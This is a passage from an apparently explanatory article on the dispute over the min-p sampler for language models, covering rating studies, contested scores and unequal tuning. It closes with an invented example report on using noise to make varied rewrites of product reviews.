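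This does not prove that the methods are equally good. With the loose cut-off, min-p had the highest average on both measures at all three temperatures, though usually by little. Ordinary sampling provides a rough check on how much of that lead could be chance, because it has no cut-off and so was the same method in the strict and loose halves of the study. At T = 1, its diversity score was 7.08 in one half and 7.66 in the other, a larger gap than min-p's diversity lead over ordinary sampling at any temperature in the loose half.

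Everyone rated the same set of three stories for each setting, so more raters would not have solved this problem. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each diversity score describes only that one set. A better study would have used many sets per setting, even if fewer people rated each one.

#### The authors' reply

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim about how many software projects used min-p, and ran a second human study, which they describe in the revised paper. They explain that the software in the first study had applied the temperature after removing unlikely tokens, which weakens the effect of any cut-off. Raters had also overlooked broken text, giving 7 or 8 out of 10 to a story with the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern". For the second study, Nguyen and colleagues told raters to penalise incoherence.

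Each cell below gives quality, then diversity. The strict cut-offs are 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p, and the loose ones are 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p.

| Setting | Ordinary sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, strict | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 |
| T = 2, strict | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 |
| T = 3, strict | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 |
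| T = 1, loose | 7.20 / 6.50 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| T = 2, loose | 1.30 / 1.33 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| T = 3, loose | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p clearly tolerates high temperatures better. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that it has a large advantage only at temperatures so high that lowering them would improve the text, so a user who can choose the temperature gains nothing from that advantage.

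Whether that is right depends partly on the 7.80 score, which Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published ratings should be 5.80. The revised paper still prints 7.80. If 7.80 is correct, loose min-p at T = 2 gave the most diverse result in the study and belongs on the frontier. If 5.80 is correct, ordinary sampling at T = 1 beats it on both measures.

The rest of the frontier consists of strict min-p at T = 1 and T = 2. But at T = 2 it leads top-p by only 0.13 points on each measure, less than the standard error of any of those scores. The second study's diversity ratings are also a problem, because raters saw one complete story per setting instead of the earlier three short samples and had nothing to compare it with.

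#### Unequal tuning

Nguyen and colleagues also had a language model compare stories from each method with stories from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues counted about twice as many settings tested for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for ordinary sampling.

Testing more settings raises a method's expected best score, even if the extra settings are no better. Each win rate in this test had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points (a margin of error of about 3.7). If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 standard errors, or 2.9 points, too high. A method tested at only one setting doesn't get this advantage. Min-p's best win rate was 56.5%, at T = 1.5 with a fraction of 0.1, but the same setting won 52.9% with a different random seed.

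To give each sampler equal tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine model sizes, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, on the math problems in GSM8K. They used 31 temperatures and six cut-offs each for top-k, top-p and min-p, then compared the best scores from equal numbers of randomly chosen settings. Schaeffer's (2025) blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which shares the paper's title, reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. The original min-p authors pointed out that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better on two models.

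The sweep is good evidence against a general accuracy advantage for min-p, but it does not test the trade-off because it measured only accuracy. Many models also did best at low temperatures, where Nguyen and colleagues agree that min-p and top-p perform alike. Their own trade-off test used 20 settings for each method on GSM8K and measured diversity only among correct answers. Min-p came closer to the frontier, but they tested only one model, Mistral 7B.

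Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users commonly pick one and keep it. For a user who wants T = 2, min-p is probably the safer choice. For a user who can tune both the temperature and the cut-off, there is little evidence that min-p gives a better trade-off. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, and that more research is needed to establish that all samplers perform alike after equal tuning.

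The dispute is unsettled. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, complains that the revised paper kept its central claims and that conferences repeatedly rejected the critique. Schaeffer also sees the same fault in p-less sampling, a newer method with no cut-off to tune. For the main results, its authors compared it with rivals at their default settings. In their wider sweep, one model scored 0.267 with p-less and 0.264 with a well-chosen top-p.

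### A model report

The following report is for an invented system that turns negative product reviews into positive ones. Where an entry has five numbers, they are in the same order as the five noise levels.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 500 reviews, five rewrites of each at every setting |
| System | Encoder and decoder, greedy decoding, noise on the latent code during generation only; code coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 |
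| Noise scale σ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Diversity (100 − self-BLEU, up to four words) | 0, 7, 24, 41, 58 |
| Content kept | 91%, 90%, 82%, 63%, 35% |
| Fluent | 96%, 96%, 92%, 83%, 61% |
| Positive, content kept and fluent | 79%, 78%, 68%, 45%, 20% |
| Collapsed (counted as failures above) | 0%, 0%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% |
| Rival | The same model without noise, sampled at five temperatures; at diversity 24 it keeps the content in 86% of rewrites, 4 points more than noise (95% interval 1 to 7) |
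| Scoring | A language model, which agreed with human readers on 270 of 300 rewrites; 95% intervals of at most 5 points either way |
| Worst outputs at σ = 0.5 | "The pasta here is wonderful." "This light vacuum is light soup." |

A developer could see from this report that σ = 0.25 adds almost no variety, that σ = 1 ruins most rewrites, and that ordinary sampling keeps more of the content at a diversity of 24. They could not tell whether sampling also keeps more of it at a diversity of 41, or whether noise would do better if the decoder had been trained with it. σ = 0.5 also might not suit another model.

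Five rewrites with a self-BLEU diversity of 24 might all praise the same feature. The test could also miss rare but serious errors. If one rewrite in 10,000 contained an invented safety claim, the 2,500 rewrites at one setting would have only a 22% chance of including at least one.

The report also does not show how many reviews end up without a usable rewrite. At σ = 0.5, 68% of the rewrites succeed on all three criteria. That could mean that 68% of the reviews get five good rewrites and the rest get none, or that every review gets three or four. The developer could publish all the outputs with their scores so that readers can count the successes for each review.
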